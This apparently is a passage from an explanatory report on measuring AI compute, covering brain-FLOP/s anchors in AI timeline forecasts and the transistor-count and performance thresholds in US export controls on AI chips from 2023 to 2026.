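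One of Carlsmith's methods converts hardware measures into FLOP/s by comparing how much the brain and computers communicate internally. A comparison with the V100 gives about 1e14 FLOP/s. Another version estimates how quickly signals cross the brain's network, then applies the ratio of FLOP/s to network speed found in supercomputers. This gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, which is 100 to 3,000 times higher. Like FLOP/s per transistor, that ratio is not fixed. Carlsmith called these estimates extremely preliminary.

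At Carlsmith's central figure of 1e15 FLOP/s, one H100 has about the same peak speed as a brain. At 1e20 FLOP/s, matching a brain would take 100,000 of them. The gap is larger in Cotra's neural network anchors, where a model with ten times the FLOP/s also has ten times the parameters, and the training data grows with roughly the 0.8 power of the parameters. Each tenfold increase in FLOP/s then multiplies the training requirement by 10^1.8, or about 63. Going from 1e15 to 1e20 FLOP/s multiplies it by a billion. That is 30 doublings, which take 22 years at a doubling time of T = 0.75 years and 75 years at T = 2.5.

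### Whether a factor of two matters

Correcting a sparse rating makes little statistical difference when the range for the requirement is that wide. If a forecaster's typical error about the requirement is a factor of 1,000 in either direction, overstating the supply by a constant factor of two increases the typical (root-mean-square) error of the forecast by about 0.5%, measured in orders of magnitude. In Cotra's model, it would raise the probability for 2050 from 47% to about 49%, a change too small to affect any sensible decision.

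Uncertainty about the brain is a reason to ignore mistakes of a factor of two, but not a mistake of a factor of 12,000, such as entering transistor counts as FLOP/s. That mistake would increase the same typical error by 69%. Cotra's model would then have in 2050 the supply it should have had in about 2037, and its probability for 2050 would fall from 47% to about 22%.

How much a small error matters also depends on what the forecast is for. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, valued Cotra's method for the limits it puts on the date, while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. A claim that developers will probably be able to afford the computation this century can still hold if the date shifts by nine months, or even 2.5 years, but it might not if the date shifts by 34 years.

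The usual reply is that forecasters should remove a known bias however wide the range. A wide range allows for the truth to lie on either side of the estimate, but a bias shifts the whole range in one direction. Widening the range to cover the bias would also add probability on the wrong side. Removing the bias takes one division and requires no further knowledge of the brain.

Small biases can also add up. Cotra's three hardware corrections of 2022 were each a factor of three or less, small enough to dismiss on its own, but all three were in the same direction and together came to a factor of about ten. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* likewise notes that the report's smaller errors were in the same direction as the large one. If the errors had been independent, some would probably have cancelled out, but a forecaster can't count on that, especially when several inputs come from the same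 out-of-date chip.

The reply is convincing when the size and direction of the bias are known, as with a sparse rating or a missing utilisation factor. It doesn't support adjustments that are themselves guesses. Cotra, for example, had a reasonable argument for assuming that algorithmic progress would be slower than the measured rate, but the adjustment made her forecast worse.

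## When a transistor count is used because performance cannot be checked

When nobody can check a chip's performance, a transistor count can be the better measure. The US Commerce Department has used one for this reason since January 2025 in its export controls on AI chips. The controls apply to data-centre chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic dies in square millimetres. The department relies partly on foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs, to enforce these limits.

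A foundry often can't tell how fast a customer's chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the rule that introduced the transistor count, gives several reasons. Customers who plan to divert chips to China may understate their performance. Performance is hard to work out from a design file, and a contract may forbid the foundry from analysing it. The foundry may also ship bare dies, which another company joins in a package that exceeds the limits. But a foundry always knows which manufacturing process it used, and it can learn from the packaging company how many transistors the finished package holds.

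### Three ways to overcome a presumption

Under the January 2025 rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14 nm or newer process is a controlled AI chip that requires an export licence. They can overcome this presumption in three ways.

One depends on who designed the chip. If US officials have approved the designer, its own statement of the chip's TPP and performance density is enough. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including NVIDIA, AMD and Apple. Other designers based in Taiwan or in a group of mostly allied countries could qualify as "authorized" if they agreed to supply information for the foundry's reports to the department. Since April 2026, they have also had to apply for approval, and their authorized status ends 180 days after they apply.

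In the other two ways, whoever packages the chip must attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The packager must be either the foundry itself, working outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, or an approved packaging company. The rule therefore uses the transistor count unless officials trust the designer, in which case it uses performance figures.

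The limit is higher for chips without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory in most AI chip packages. It is 35 billion transistors for exports completed in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The rule doesn't mention 2028, so on a literal reading the limit would fall back to 30 billion for that year. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not fill this gap when it reprinted the text in February 2025 to correct a different error.

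The higher limit makes some sense because a chip with slow memory is poorly suited to generating text. A designer could put the memory on the chip instead, as Groq does, but at six transistors per bit, even 40 billion transistors would hold only about 830 megabytes.

### Density times area

The rule's "approximated transistor count" is usually an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre by the area of the die. The packager adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package and leaves out memory chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges that the result may be well above the true number, since real designs rarely fill their area as densely as the process allows. In borderline cases, a company may instead estimate the number of transistors from the chip's layout file.

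Multiplying a process's transistor density by die area gives the same figure for any two chips of equal size made on that process. Suppose a process can fit 140 million transistors per square millimetre, and a foundry uses it to make two 200-square-millimetre dies, both with an actual density of about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, like the H100. One is an AI chip with the H100's performance density. The other is an ordinary processor with the low ratio of FLOP/s to transistors estimated earlier for NVIDIA's Vera.

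| | AI chip | Ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|
| Die area (square millimetres) | 200 | 200 |
| Approximated transistor count | 28 billion | 28 billion |
| Actual transistor count | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| TPP | about 3,900 | about 40 |
| Performance density | 19 | 0.2 |

Both chips pass the 30-billion-transistor test, although the AI chip exceeds the performance limits for data-centre chips. If both dies were 250 square millimetres, the approximated count would be 35 billion, and the foundry would have to presume that both chips were controlled, which would be correct for the AI chip but wrong for the ordinary processor.

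A screening test can tolerate overestimates better than a forecast can. It picks out chips that need a closer look, so it needs a figure that someone can verify and a limit that few AI chips fall below. An overestimate does limited harm if the company can then examine the layout file or apply for a licence. A forecast needs a figure proportional to computation, but the approximated count is identical for two chips whose TPP differs by a factor of about 100. Adding up these counts over a foundry's whole output would also mix phone and laptop processors with AI chips, so the total would be a poor measure of how much AI computation the chips could do.

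### Why 50 billion was too high

The department had used a transistor count before. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced a warning sign for foundries, which applied to products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. A foundry that received such an order had to investigate it, whatever the customer claimed about performance. By January 2025, the department had concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance limits. The warning sign did not cover those chips, and customers could order a die just below the threshold and have another company combine it with others.

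The threshold of 50 billion transistors roughly suited the A100 of 2020, but newer chips get more performance from each transistor. The next table uses actual transistor counts, on the assumption that a smaller chip of the same design would have the same performance per transistor.

| Design | TPP per billion transistors | Transistors needed for a TPP of 4,800 | TPP with 30 billion transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
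| A100 (2020) | 92 | 52 billion | 2,800 |
| H100 (2022) | 198 | 24 billion | 5,900 |
| Rubin (2026) | 417 | 12 billion | 12,500 |

On these figures, even the 30-billion limit is too high to catch every controlled chip. A data-centre chip with the H100's ratio would reach the lower TPP limit of 1,600 with 8 billion transistors, and its performance density would be more than three times the limit of 5.92. The Bureau of Industry and Security, however, considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the 30-billion limit would be an advanced AI chip.

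Multiplying density by area gives some protection, because it overstates the count. On the 140-million process, the largest die that could pass would be 214 square millimetres. At the H100's performance density, that die would have a TPP of about 4,200, compared with 5,900 for a chip that actually has 30 billion transistors.

Lowering the limit to 8 billion would catch more AI chips but also many ordinary ones, such as Apple's M1 laptop chip, which has 16 billion transistors. A limit of 30 billion is a reasonable compromise if the main concern is large AI chips, since a chip with 30 billion transistors and the same TPP per transistor as the H100 has three eighths of the H100's TPP. This limit will become less effective as designs improve, and the planned increases for chips without HBM will loosen it further.

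### Small chips and dummy transistors

In its comments on the rule, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) asked the department to exempt all chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, arguing that they were far below the warning threshold and unlikely to be used to train AI. Such chips could already pass if the foundry or an approved company packaged them, so the exemption would mainly have helped designers who used other packaging companies.

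Another company could join several exempt dies into one fast chip. The association anticipated this objection and offered to limit the exemption to chips without HBM or equivalent capability, such as connections between dies. That limit would remove much of the risk. Some controlled chips would still qualify, since a chip with 10 billion transistors and the H100's ratio of TPP to transistors would have a TPP of about 2,000. That is only an eighth of the H100's performance.

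The association also pointed out that when a foundry sends dies to an approved packaging company, it needs that company's attestation about the finished package before the package exists, so the attestation can describe only the planned design. A transistor count is easier to verify than performance, but the foundry still has to trust the packaging company to build what it planned.

The association also asked for the count to exclude "dummy" transistors, which do no computing. Designers include them so that manufacturing steps such as etching and polishing work evenly across the chip. The association said the rule gave no guidance on whether to count them.

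The request to subtract dummy transistors doesn't fit the rule's main method, which multiplies density by area and never counts individual transistors. It makes sense only for the estimate from the layout file, and the rule already seems to disallow it there, because companies must include "both active and passive" transistors. The rule doesn't define "passive", but a non-functional transistor is an obvious candidate.

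Excluding dummy transistors would make the count a slightly better guide to computation but make the test harder to apply. Someone would have to work out from the layout file which transistors were non-functional, and the department turned to transistor counts partly because foundries may not be free to analyse their customers' designs. Stating clearly that dummies count would be simpler, and a designer close to the limit could allow for them.

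### How designers adapted to performance limits

Limits on rated performance are closer to what the department wants to control, but designers can adapt their chips to avoid them. The first limits, in October 2022, covered chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which had slower links, and DeepSeek was still able to train V3 on it.

In October 2023, the department replaced the test of link speed with a test of performance density. A limit on TPP alone would have let a designer divide a fast chip into several small ones, each below the limit. The new test prevents this because dividing a chip doesn't change its performance density. Four chips, each with a quarter of the H100's TPP and a quarter of its area, would each have the H100's performance density of 19.

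A designer can still lower performance density by making a large chip slow. NVIDIA did this with the H20, which it rated at 148 trillion dense 16-bit FLOP/s, for a TPP of 2,368. On a die the size of the H100's, that is a performance density of 2.9. Exports to China required a licence if the chip had a TPP of at least 2,400 and a performance density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20 was just below the TPP threshold in the first case and the density threshold in the second.

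The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, but its memory bandwidth is 4 trillion bytes per second, about 19% higher than the H100's, so it could generate text slightly faster for a single user. Neither TPP nor performance density reflects this advantage.

The department added a bandwidth limit in January 2026, when it eased its policy on some exports to China. According to the Federal Register (2026), officials now consider applications case by case, instead of refusing them by default, if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out are eligible, so companies can't design new ones to fit the limits.

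An independent American laboratory must also confirm the performance of each shipment, although it may test a sample instead of every chip. This check is possible because the exporter has finished chips to test. A foundry may have only bare dies, and their performance depends partly on what another company does with them.

### The rule in 2026

The foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, also issued in January 2025. In May 2025, soon after the foundry rule took effect, the department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. This made it unclear whether a foundry still needed a licence to send advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China.

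John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, warned the department in an August 2026 letter that this ambiguity left a loophole (*Moolenaar*, 2026). He wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of dies for its Ascend AI chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC in 2023 and 2024, using the company Sophgo as a front. Many chip companies were already following the stricter interpretation of the rule, but he feared that others would use the ambiguity as an excuse not to. He asked the department either to confirm that the licence requirement still applied or to write a separate one for foundries and packaging companies.

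The department chose the second option in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule and tightened the controls on foundries. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that foundries and packaging companies now need a licence to export a controlled advanced chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

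The November rule also removed both attestation routes for designers that are located in, or whose ultimate parent company is based in, China, Russia and other listed countries, including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. A chip from one of these designers is now presumed to be controlled however few transistors it has, unless the designer is approved or authorized. The 30-billion-transistor limit still applies to designers elsewhere.

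*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a Korean trade newspaper report, says that small designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes. It describes the change as a way to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from dividing AI chips into pieces below the threshold and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. Attestations can't prevent this, because each package does have fewer than 30 billion transistors. The performance limits include a density test to catch small, efficient chips, but the foundry rule has no such test.

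The November rule uses rated performance for data centres. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 200 GB300s by their FP4 rating. TPP is more practical here because a data centre's chips are usually finished products with published ratings.

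Closing the transistor-count routes has already delayed some ordinary chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has held back shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checks whether they comply. The affected products include chips for phones and self-driving cars. The presumption that these are AI chips dates from January 2025, although Tom's Hardware presents it as new. In November, some designers lost the option of overcoming it with a low transistor count.

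Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israel-based designers of advanced chips can't qualify as authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless US officials have already approved them.
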